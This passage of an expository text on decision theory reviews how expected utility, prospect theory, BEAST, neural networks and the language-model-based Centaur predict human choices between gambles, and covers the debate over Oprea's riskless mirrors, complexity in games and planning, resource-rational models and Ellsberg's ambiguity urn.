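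On half the trials, a cue indicated that one answer had a 75% chance of being right. People should rely more on the cue when their own impression is less reliable, just as someone with a weak impression of drifting dots should choose the more common direction. They did so when the patches were faint. But when the tilts varied, they relied on the cue less than they did with clear, identical patches, even though they made more mistakes.

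Their confidence showed the same error. In a second experiment, people were more confident with varied tilts than with faint patches, although they were right equally often. In a third, they could skip a judgement in exchange for a 75% chance of being marked correct, and they skipped fewer varied trials than faint ones.

A Bayesian model that accounts for the noise in seeing but not the noise in averaging reproduced these mistakes. Noise in averaging makes impressions more extreme. An observer who doesn't know this mistakes an extreme impression for strong evidence, and so sees less need for the cue.

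This is good evidence that people can misjudge their own reliability in a purely visual task, so the division between visual and intellectual tasks does not separate good judgement from bad. It is weaker evidence about written gambles, because nobody in these experiments had to choose between them. People also don't always overrate themselves when they have to combine information. Jarvstad's participants had to add four numbers in their heads, and after hundreds of attempts most of them still underestimated how good they were at it.

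## How accurately the models predict choices

Allais chose his gambles to elicit choices that violate expected utility, and Birnbaum chose his to elicit choices that violate prospect theory. They showed that neither theory holds for every choice between gambles. But problems chosen this way are a poor sample of the choices people face, so we can't use them to estimate how often either theory's predictions are wrong.

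A theory can fail these tests and still predict well, because in many choices one option is clearly better. Nearly everyone would take a 60% chance of $50 over a 30% chance of $40, and expected utility, prospect theory and a simple comparison of average payouts all predict this. The theory that fits best also differs from person to person. Camerer (1998), in *Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, notes that when researchers fit theories to each person separately, expected utility usually comes out best for a large minority. If half of a group follows expected utility and the other half distorts probabilities, the group's pooled choices will violate expected utility even though it describes half of the members.

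Economists have often defended expected utility as a useful approximation that will have some counterexamples. Camerer replies that there is no reason to keep it if a newer theory predicts everything it does and more. He and David Harless had pooled 23 data sets with more than 2,000 choices and scored each theory on accuracy, with a penalty for each pattern of choices it allowed. When the gambles had different sets of possible payoffs, expected utility was not the best theory at any size of penalty. Prospect theory did better when the penalty was small, and the simpler theory that people choose the highest average payout did better when it was large.

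### Scoring a prediction

Harless and Camerer scored theories on choices people had already made. A harder test is to predict what share of people will choose each option in new problems.

The simplest score is the percentage of problems in which the model predicts the majority choice. Suppose 52% of people take gamble A in one problem and 95% take it in another, and a model predicts 49% and 55%. It gets the first majority wrong, although it is only 3 points out, and the second one right, although it is 40 points out. Mean squared error measures the size of the misses. If $p_j$ is the real share in problem $j$ and $\hat p_j$ is the predicted share, then

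$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\hat p_j - p_j)^2.$$

The first problem adds 0.0009 to the sum and the second adds 0.16.

No model can reduce this error to zero, because each real share comes from a limited number of people and so is partly luck. Completeness allows for this by measuring how much of the achievable improvement over a crude baseline a model captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

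If guessing 50% every time gives an error of 0.05, a theory gives 0.02 and the lowest achievable error is 0.01, the theory is 75% complete because it achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in error. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error exactly, so researchers often use the error of the best machine-learning model they can train. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) explain in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that when a theory falls short of this benchmark, the gap can reveal features of behaviour that the theory has left out.

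### Nearly ten thousand problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this kind on choices between gambles, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected online choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier data set, and paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice.

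Instead of picking a formula for utility, they had a neural network learn one. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers to reduce the prediction error. In the expected-utility model, the network could produce almost any utility curve, but the model then had to weight the utilities by the stated probabilities and apply the logit rule. If it predicted badly, the researchers could blame expected utility itself and not a poor choice of curve. They then loosened the constraints, testing each model on about 1,000 problems that it had not seen in training:

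| Model | What training could adjust | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | The utility curve and the probability weights | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves, two weighting functions, and when to use each | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything, including how one gamble affects the value of the other | 84.8% |

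The learned utility curve flattened as amounts grew, much as Bernoulli supposed. The learned weighting function exaggerated low and medium probabilities, but much less than prospect theory usually assumes. The 1992 version of prospect theory predicted choices better than the version that weights each probability separately when data were as limited as in earlier experiments, but slightly worse when there were more data. One possible reason is that the 1992 version can never assign a higher value to a dominated gamble than to the one that dominates it, although people sometimes choose the dominated gamble.

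The biggest improvement came from letting a gamble's value depend on the alternative, especially the alternative's payoffs. The mixture of theories achieves most of this improvement by blending familiar components. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. The blend for each problem depends on features such as the largest and smallest payoffs. When one gamble dominates the other, the model instead predicts a fixed share of choices for each gamble.

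### What a gap of three points means

The unconstrained network predicts the majority choice in about 34 more problems per thousand than expected utility does, but this score leaves out much of the difference between the models. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (Hong, Fan and Wang, 2026) reports both majority-choice accuracy and squared error for formulas found by searching the same data. A program evolved formulas over many generations, with a language model suggesting improvements, and kept those that predicted best for their length. The last column below is the square root of the squared error, which gives the typical miss in percentage points.

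| Formula | Majority choices predicted | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every problem | 50.4% | 0.0488 | 22 |
| Average payouts | 77.2% | 0.0256 | 16 |
| Expected utility | 81.3% | 0.0221 | 15 |
| Prospect theory | 82.4% | 0.0200 | 14 |
| Formula with the lowest error | 81.1% | 0.0190 | 14 |

Average payouts alone predict 77% of majority choices, so most of expected utility's success comes from people's preference for gambles with higher average payouts. Prospect theory predicts only about one percentage point more of the majority choices than expected utility, but its squared error is nearly a tenth lower. The last formula has the lowest error, even though it predicts fewer majority choices correctly than prospect theory. It uses one set of parameters to value the gambles when calculating how far A is ahead, and another set when calculating how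 far B is ahead.

Assuming perfect prediction is possible, expected utility is 55% complete on these figures and prospect theory 59%. The true percentages are higher because no model can predict choices perfectly. If the lowest achievable error were 0.01, for example, they would be 69% and 74%.

Hong and colleagues say their search rediscovered the two classical theories. This is weaker evidence for the theories than it sounds, because the language model they used was presumably trained on text about both and was instructed to act as an expert in behavioural decision models. The formulas are also more flexible than the theories they resemble. The "expected utility" formula can use a different utility curve for each gamble, whereas an expected-utility maximiser has only one.

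### Online and laboratory choices

Even a very large data set can be unrepresentative. People who faced similar problems in laboratories at two Israeli universities chose more consistently than Peterson and colleagues' online participants. When one gamble dominated the other, the share of participants who took the better one was nearly always between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and ranged from 62% to 97% online.

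These differences affect what a network learns. A network trained on the laboratory choices had a mean squared error of about 0.005 on new laboratory problems, but 0.028 on online problems. Networks trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory problems, despite having far more training data.

Much of the gap between the two kinds of network on the online problems looks like noise. More than half of it disappears if we assume that 28% of online participants were guessing and that the rest chose like laboratory participants but less consistently. Under these assumptions, an option that 90% of people would choose in the laboratory attracts about 72% online. This makes the mixture of theories harder to interpret. In the 16% of online problems where one gamble dominates the other, the model predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the dominant gamble, and that share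 may partly reflect how many people were guessing.

### Starting from a theory

The BEAST model ("best estimate and sampling tools") has no weighting function. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes it as valuing a gamble by adding a best estimate of the average payout to the results of mental sampling, in which a person imagines a few draws from the gamble. Some of these imagined draws are biased, for example towards the worst payoff.

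In the earlier choice between a 10% chance of 32 and a certain 3, the gamble pays 0.2 more on average. But someone who imagines five draws at the stated odds has a 59% chance of imagining only zeros, so her samples will often favour the certain 3.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which entries that used BEAST took the top two places. Teams received data on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. An entry's score was the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner, a machine-learning program whose inputs included BEAST's predictions and the psychological tendencies behind them, scored 23.7. The runner-up, which was based on BEAST and used no machine learning, scored 22.7.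 The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

The organisers also compared theories on 48 problems in which people chose from stated odds without feedback. BEAST's mean squared error was 0.010 and prospect theory's was 0.020, although BEAST's parameters had been fitted to a wider set of choices. A version of prospect theory without choice noise, which predicts that everyone takes the gamble the theory scores higher, had an error of 0.141. Adding noise to prospect theory reduced the error far more than switching from prospect theory to BEAST did.

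The organisers named the winning program BEAST-GB. In the full article, published in 2025, Plonsky and colleagues report that it predicted choices in two large data sets more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than direct extrapolation from people's choices in other settings. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST on its own predicts less accurately than an unconstrained network once there is enough data, but it can evidently still improve a machine-learning model that uses it as an input.

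Which theory predicts choices best is less settled. Agassi and Plonsky (2024) point out in *Beyond analytic bounds* that versions of BEAST won two prediction competitions, while a version of prospect theory did best in a large comparison by Lisheng He and colleagues.

### Gambles described in words

All these models need payoffs and probabilities as inputs, but people often have only a description. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used a language model to describe pairs of gambles without numbers, then had about 31 people choose between the options in each pair. One pair offered either 1 for certain or a gamble that paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. The gamble always pays more, so nobody who saw the numbers would have a good reason to take the certain 1. But participants read only that the first option was consistent but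 "cannot offer any surprisingly high rewards", while the second would suit risk-takers hoping for a larger gain. From that description, a cautious person could reasonably pick the worse option.

Marantz and Plonsky compared several ways of predicting choices in 100 held-out problems:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained further on choices from both worded and numerical problems | 0.0110 |
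| GPT-4o, trained further on choices from worded problems only | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on worded problems and on artificial choices generated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Features based on BEAST, which a language model extracted from the descriptions | 0.0395 |

The order reversed on problems with numbers, where BEAST-GB had an error of about 0.009 and GPT-4o had 0.0104. The failure of the BEAST features is only weak evidence about behavioural theory in general, since Marantz and Plonsky tried only one theory and relied on a language model to translate it. But it shows how much the theories depend on the experimenter's numbers. Expected utility makes no prediction without estimates of how large and how likely someone will think a "larger possible gain" is, and the theory doesn't provide those estimates.

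### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a model that predicts behaviour from words. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The experiments covered memory, learning, planning and gambles, including Peterson and colleagues' problems.

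Binz and colleagues excluded a tenth of the participants from Centaur's training data and measured the probability it assigned to each choice those people made. The geometric mean was 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models, one of them a version of prospect theory, and 56% for Llama, the language model Centaur was fine-tuned from. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. However, its training data included other people's choices in the same experiments, so part of its advantage could come from having learned how people typically respond to those particular tasks.

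Experiments missing from the training data are a better test. Centaur predicted choices well when a learning task from the training data had a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. It also predicted choices well in a task with three options resembling slot machines, although it had not trained on any three-option version. It predicted choices better than Llama in logical reasoning tasks, which were not in the training data, but Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to compare it with.

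Critics mostly object to treating this as progress towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since the same method could fit data from almost any source, including behaviour that no human could produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching human answers is not enough and that researchers should also compare the mechanisms that produce them.

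Other critics question the predictions themselves. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ greatly from a person's. Musslick (2025) accepts that a simulator need not explain anything, just as a program can predict a protein's shape without modelling how it folds, but argues that Centaur is not yet reliable enough to stand in for human participants.

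The objection that a model can predict choices without describing how people make them also applies to expected utility when it is read as a theory of how people think. Dawes and Corrigan's crude sums predicted expert judgements well without resembling how the experts thought. An accurate predictor may also be hard to turn into an explanation. Reichman and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts a car if it has enough of the features that matter to her. Weights that predict her choices are easy to find if they can be any numbers. But an explanation might require every weight to be 0 or 1, so that each feature either matters or doesn't, and no known method can find such weights efficiently in general.

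### Predicting outside the task

In most of these tests, the new choices closely resemble the ones used to fit the models. But if the utility curve that fits a person's choices between gambles describes a stable trait, it should also help predict how she bids in an auction or how much insurance she buys.

Daniel Friedman, Mark Isaac, Duncan James and Shyam Sunder argue in *Risky Curves* (2014) that utility curves measured in one task predict little outside it, and that the estimates depend heavily on how researchers elicit them. In an earlier experiment, Isaac and James had estimated the same people's attitudes to risk from their bids in an auction and from the prices they put on gambles, and the two sets of estimates disagreed. The book recommends looking at people's circumstances instead. For example, the owner of a nearly bankrupt firm may take a reckless bet, whatever the shape of her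 utility curve, because her creditors will bear most of any loss.

Camerer's evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to prospect theory. He lists nine patterns that the theory explains and expected utility does not easily explain, such as racetrack bettors' fondness for long shots and investors' reluctance to sell shares at a loss. Researchers had predicted at least two of the nine before anyone observed them. But these predictions are about how people in general tend to choose. None uses a curve measured from one person's choices between gambles to predict what that person will do at the racetrack, and Friedman and colleagues say that kind of prediction fails.

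## When the problem is clear but hard to calculate

Expected utility theory assumes that people multiply and add without effort or error. A utility curve measured from someone's choices between gambles may predict little about her choices in other settings because it partly reflects how hard she found the gambles to value. To test how much the assumption matters, researchers can tell people every option, payoff and probability but make the options' values harder to calculate, or they can keep the same arithmetic but remove the risk.

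### Gambles without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared gambles with versions that carried no risk. People saw sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 boxes containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the gamble, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls the deterministic mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, so this example paid $2.50 for certain. Each person valued both versions by choosing between the set and a list of certain amounts that rose in $1 steps. Attitudes to risk can't affect the value of a mirror, so valuing it above or below its average is a mistake.

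People nevertheless valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles. They overvalued 10 boxes of $25 and undervalued 90 boxes of $25, and they exaggerated small average losses and understated large ones. Tversky and Kahneman explained this pattern by probability weighting. In the main experiment, with 184 people, the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles.

Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. Someone who refuses a gamble on 50 boxes of $14 and 50 boxes of −$10 may hate losing. But the mirror of that gamble pays the average of the boxes, $2, for certain, so refusing it only gives up $2.

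People who showed these patterns more strongly in the gambles also tended to show them more strongly in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of people showed them in the gambles alone. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of valuing gambles and is poor evidence of how people feel about risk.

Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic does not seem to be the problem. Oprea suggests that people instead avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. Replacing the list of choices with another standard method of eliciting prices changed people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

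### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in 2025 that many of Oprea's participants were confused. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the 25% who got every question right, the median valuation of the mirrors matched their average payout, while the median valuation of the gambles followed prospect theory. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier experiments by other researchers, about 3% of participants did so.

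Careless answers can look like probability weighting. Suppose three-quarters of people correctly value one mirror at $2.50 and another at $22.50, and the rest pick numbers at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's averages are $5 and $20. The group appears to treat 10% as 20% and 90% as 80%, although nobody is weighting probabilities. People who answer at random will also make similar errors with gambles and mirrors, which could explain some of the correlation between those errors.

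Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that the objection depends on using medians. If five people value a $2.50 mirror at $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, $8 and $12, the median is correct but the mean is $5.50. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of the mirrors still departed from the average payout in the direction that prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of the individual departures were in that direction, and the correlation between valuations of gambles and mirrors was about as strong as before.

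Oprea also says he wrote the comprehension questions to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before continuing, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. He thinks the errors mostly identify people who made little effort. In his reply to Data Colada, he says that what the blog calls measurement error is the kind of behaviour he designed the mirrors to measure.

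Oprea is right that a median can hide a minority's mistakes. But his averages cannot show whether that minority used a shortcut, misread the rules or guessed. Of these, only a shortcut that people also use with gambles would explain why someone who understands a gamble still values it the way prospect theory predicts.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational or limited to risk, and they based their theory partly on how people perceive things like brightness and temperature. Oprea nearly agrees in his reply to the blog, saying his results favour reading prospect theory as a description of shortcuts instead of tastes. They still disagree mainly about whether his original article presented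 the results as a refutation of prospect theory.

### Checking what people thought they were choosing

Researchers can settle some of this by asking people what they think each option pays. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies, a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical problem, people chose between a plain amount, such as $16 for certain, and a 50% chance of $30. In the riskless version, they chose between $16 and 0.5 × $30, both for certain. The plain amount was $1 more than the alternative's average in half of the problems and $1 less in the other half, so someone who always took the higher average would choose the plain amount 50% of the time.

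The table shows results for people who filled in each option's possible payoffs just before choosing. The last column shows the common-ratio effect, which is how much less often people chose the safer option, or its riskless equivalent, when both sides of the problem were multiplied by 0.2.

| Problems | Chose the plain amount | Common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 74% | 15 points |
| All riskless problems | 55% | 6 points |
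| Riskless problems that people mistook for gambles | 71% | 23 points |
| Riskless problems that people did not mistake for gambles | 53% | 4 points |

People mistook a riskless problem for a gamble only 12% of the time, but those cases accounted for about half of the apparent caution in the riskless problems and nearly half of the common-ratio effect.

Bernheim and colleagues also tested 1,200 people with a format much closer to Oprea's. With an on-screen reminder that the riskless problems involved no risk, people chose the plain amount in 53% of those problems, compared with 76% of the gambles. They still picked the worse option in 27% of the riskless problems, but their mistakes were split almost evenly between the plain amount and the alternative. The difficulty therefore led to many errors but little apparent caution.

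The same experiment counts against Oprea's view that comprehension errors mainly reflect low effort. If low effort caused the caution, people who answered every comprehension question correctly should have been less cautious with gambles. Instead, they were slightly more cautious, choosing the certain amount 81% of the time, compared with 75% for everyone else. They showed no such caution in the riskless problems.

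In these experiments people chose between two options, whereas Oprea's participants valued each set of boxes, so difficulty may still distort valuations more than choices. Earlier choice experiments had produced conflicting results. In one by Ferdinand Vieider, which Oprea cites, people treated gambles and mirrors almost identically, but one by George Wu, which Data Colada describes, found large differences.

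Another problem with using riskless tasks to isolate difficulty is that risk itself may make a choice difficult. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, examined 948 problems from Peterson and colleagues' data in which people chose five times in a row between the same gamble and certain payment. More people chose inconsistently when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.53 across problems. Inconsistency is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since people may also switch because they like both options equally. But if risk does make choices harder, a riskless problem is easier than the gamble it copies, and its results could understate how much difficulty affects choices between gambles.

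### Odds that people have to work out

Someone may know every probability in a problem and still not know the odds of the outcomes she cares about. Hong and colleagues asked 2,640 people to imagine being suppliers who could promote their product to one of two customers. Participants saw each customer's chance of buying and how much the promotion would increase it. Their payoff depended on the total number of sales.

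Suppose the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 80% to 90%, or customer B's from 10% to 20%. Multiplying the two customers' chances together gives these odds:

| Promote to | No sales | One sale | Two sales | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 82% | 9% | 1 |
| B | 16% | 68% | 16% | 1 |

Someone who maximises expected utility and values a second sale less than the first should choose A. Most people did prefer the customer with the higher starting chance when the increases were equal. But they could have made the same choice just by noticing that 90% is higher than 20%.

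To find out which they were doing, Hong and colleagues showed half of the participants the odds of making no sales, one sale or two. This weakened the preference for the customer with the higher starting chance but did not lead to more sales. Among people who did not see these odds, comparing the two customers' chances after the promotion predicted 88% of majority choices, the same as expected utility. Among those who did, the comparison predicted 72% and expected utility 82%. This suggests that people mostly compared the probabilities they were shown, and used the odds of the final outcomes only when these had been calculated for them.

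The squared errors also support this reading, though less directly. For people who did not see the odds, expected utility had an error of 0.043 and the simple comparison had an error of 0.059. A formula that added the size of each increase to the comparison reduced the error to 0.033 without using the odds of the final outcomes. Only about ten people in each group faced each problem, so luck alone could add as much as 0.025 to these errors, which left the formula little room to improve. But Hong and colleagues found the formula with a computer search, so its success is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance.

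### Games of different complexity

In a game with another person, the payoffs may be clear while the probabilities depend on what the other player will do. Suppose Ann chooses top or bottom while Ben chooses left or right, and neither sees the other's choice:

| | Ben chooses left | Ben chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses top | Ann 50, Ben 10 | Ann 10, Ben 20 |
| Ann chooses bottom | Ann 20, Ben 30 | Ann 20, Ben 40 |

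Ben earns 10 more by choosing right, whatever Ann does. If Ann expects him to notice this, she should choose bottom and earn 20 instead of 10. But if she looks only at her own payoffs and treats Ben's choice as a coin toss, top seems better because it would earn her 30 on average. She would be right to choose top only if Ben had more than a 25% chance of choosing left. Bottom and right form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing their choice alone.

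*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) covers more than 90,000 decisions in 2,416 games of this general kind, about 17 times as many games as the largest earlier collection. A computer generated the games, and people played them without first learning how others played.

A neural network trained on these decisions predicted new ones better than the leading theories of play. The researchers then simplified the network into a model they could interpret. It kept two familiar ideas, that people reason about the other player and that they respond to their beliefs with some randomness, but it let the reasoning and the randomness vary with the complexity of the game. In more complex games, people were worse at working out what the other player would do and at choosing the best response.

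The complexity measure was learned from people's choices, but it also helped to explain how long people took and how uncertain they felt. This is better evidence that it captures difficulty than its fit to the choices, because a measure learned from choices might just count as complex any game that people play badly. If it does capture difficulty, predictions that use a level of choice noise estimated from easy games will overestimate how accurately people play hard ones.

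### Planning several steps ahead

The amount of calculation grows especially fast when one choice leads to another. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 100 paths two steps long and a million paths six steps long. Someone who checked one path per second would need more than 11 days to check all the six-step paths, and looking one step further would take ten times as long. Even if the rules leave nothing to chance, she still won't know which first move is best.

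Bossaerts's *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* reviews two decades of research on the uncertainty people face when a problem is clear but hard to calculate. People neither deal with this uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes nor simply avoid it.

People can reduce the work by no longer considering paths that start badly. In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues reported an experiment in which people planned routes through a small network. Each move led to a known place and gained or lost a known amount. People tended to stop thinking about a route once it reached a large loss, even if a larger gain lay beyond it. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, and model it as a higher probability of stopping after a large loss.

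Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70, while another gains 20 and then loses 20, for a total of 0. Someone comparing them has a 60% chance of stopping her calculation after the large loss, but only a 10% chance of stopping after the small gain. On average, she values the first route at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and the second at 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2, so she chooses the second.

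Loss aversion alone would not produce this choice. Someone who counts losses double but considers both routes in full would value the first at −140 + 140 = 0 and the other at 20 − 40 = −20, so she would still take the better route. Huys and colleagues found pruning beyond what loss aversion explained, and people kept pruning even when it left them much worse off. People with more symptoms of low mood, though not enough for a diagnosis, tended to prune more.

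Board games give people much more room to look ahead. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published a study of a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. The first four moves alone can go in 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 ways, or about 1.4 million. The researchers modelled a player's search roughly as follows:

1. The player scores the available moves by looking for useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with space for a fourth, and sometimes overlooks one.
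2. She discards moves that look much worse than the best.
3. She imagines the most promising move, considers the possible replies and updates her scores.
4. She repeats this until she stops searching, then plays the move with the highest score.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each player's moves to estimate how far ahead that player looked. More skilled players planned further ahead, in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on a mobile app. They were also better at remembering and reconstructing positions.

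Nobody can observe planning depth directly, and a player who recognises more patterns might seem to look further ahead than she does. The researchers therefore checked the model against response times and eye movements, and it predicted these too. These results are good evidence that people search ahead. They also show how much expected utility leaves out as a description of play. Every player wants to win, so utilities explain little of the difference between a beginner and an expert. The two differ mostly in which moves they consider, how far ahead they look, and how well they judge the positions where they stop.

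### Including the cost of thinking

Resource-rational models try to explain where people stop. They assume that a person makes the best use of limited time, attention and memory. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who have developed this approach, describe a person as using the strategy $s$ that gives the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \big(E[u \mid s] - c(s)\big).$$

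Suppose someone wants a cheaper broadband contract. Each contract she checks is equally likely to save her any amount from 0 to 100 euros, and she decides in advance how many to check before taking the best. If she checks $n$ contracts, the best one saves her $100n/(n+1)$ euros on average. The table shows her average saving minus the value of her time and effort, if each check takes the equivalent of 4 or 10 euros.

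| Contracts checked | Average saving | Left over if a check costs 4 | Left over if a check costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 58.7 | **46.7** |
| 3 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | **64.0** | 40.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 63.3 | 33.3 |

She should check four contracts if each check costs 4 euros, but only two if each costs 10. Ordinary expected utility leaves out this cost of thinking, so it implies that she should check every contract on the market. Whether the model that includes this cost predicts when she stops is a separate question from whether it is rational for her to stop early.

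Critics object that researchers can choose the cost to fit whatever people do. If she checks four contracts, any cost between 3.33 and 5 euros explains it. If she checks two, any cost between 8.33 and 16.67 euros does. The same problem arises when researchers choose which kind of cost to count. If most of the effort in Oprea's mirrors went into arithmetic, using 4 boxes instead of 100 should have helped a good deal. It did not, and he suggested instead that most of the effort goes into setting up the problem. He may be right, but he would need to measure that effort separately to show it.

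Researchers can avoid much of this problem by estimating the effort involved in one situation and using that estimate to predict behaviour in another. If the broadband customer checks four contracts when she could save up to 100 euros, the model predicts that she will check five, six or seven when she could save up to 200. If she still checks four, the model is wrong about her, unless independent evidence shows that checking has become more tiring.

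A resource-rational model predicts that people will think harder when the stakes are higher, and Oprea's experiment with students is a rough test of this. He paid the students five times as much as the online participants and trained them more thoroughly, and the patterns associated with prospect theory were weaker in both gambles and mirrors. But the students also knew more mathematics, so the improvement may have had little to do with the money.

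Another difficulty is that finding the best strategy can take more calculation than solving the original problem. Defenders of these models usually reply that people learn good strategies from experience rather than working them out each time. If so, the models should be most accurate for familiar kinds of problems.

Frederick Callaway and colleagues tested a resource-rational model of planning in 2022. Participants had to use a mouse to reveal the rewards along different routes, so the researchers could see which steps they considered and in what order. The best way to search depended on how the rewards were arranged, and people changed their searches accordingly. The model matched their searches better than any single fixed rule did. They also departed from the model systematically, which Callaway and colleagues thought might come from further, unidentified mental limits.

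## When the problem itself is not given

Someone planning a route or a move in a board game may have too much to calculate, but she knows the rules and the goal. Clara, an accountant in Leeds, is wondering whether to leave her job and take one in Bristol, and nobody has written her problem down. Expected utility theory supplies a rule for combining the inputs and a rule for choosing. Clara has to find the rest herself:

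| Input | What Clara has |
|---|---|
| Options | Go or stay, and perhaps others that she hasn't thought of |
| States | Whether the job suits her, whether she makes friends, and an unknown number of other things |
| Outcomes | A vague picture of life in Bristol |
| Probabilities | No odds that she trusts |
| Utilities | A liking for higher pay, but no settled view of how much would make up for seeing less of her sister |

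The model copes with some of these gaps much better than others.

### Unknown odds

Of the things a decision problem can leave out, economists have studied missing probabilities the most. They usually start from an example that Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe in detail in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

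| Choice | Bet on | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One colour | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Two colours | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| Two colours | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Daniel Ellsberg expected people to prefer red to black, but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and experiments have confirmed this. If a person has a probability for each colour, preferring red to black means that

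$$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black}).$$

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and taking away $P(\text{yellow})$ from both sides leaves $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. The shape of her utility function doesn't matter, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

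Most people seem to prefer bets with known odds, a pattern researchers call ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that such choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule, even though no set of probabilities can represent them.

The most popular way to absorb these choices is to give the person several probability functions instead of one. In maxmin expected utility, she calculates each option's expected utility under every function in her set $\mathcal{P}$ and judges the option by the lowest:

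$$V(f) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the last column of the table gives the value of each bet. Red is worth 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. Her choices would be the same if she were less pessimistic. If she feels sure that the urn holds at least 20 black and 20 yellow balls, black is worth 0.22 and "red or yellow" 0.56, which are still less than the alternatives. But researchers now also have to infer the set of functions, and a large enough set can accommodate a good deal of caution about anything unfamiliar.

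Ambiguity aversion may also be weaker than the urn's fame suggests. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, found it only as a secondary phenomenon. Binmore's later article *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) suggests that experimenters see little of it when they make it hard for people to suspect a rigged draw. It cites Briony Pulford's finding that merely asking people whether they trust the experimenter makes them more averse to ambiguity. Suppose someone thinks the experimenter will fill the urn after hearing her bet, so as to make her lose. She then expects black never to win and "red or yellow" to win a third of the time, so she would make Ellsberg's choices even as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. In her case, the researcher's mistake was to list only the three colours as states and leave out what the experimenter might do.

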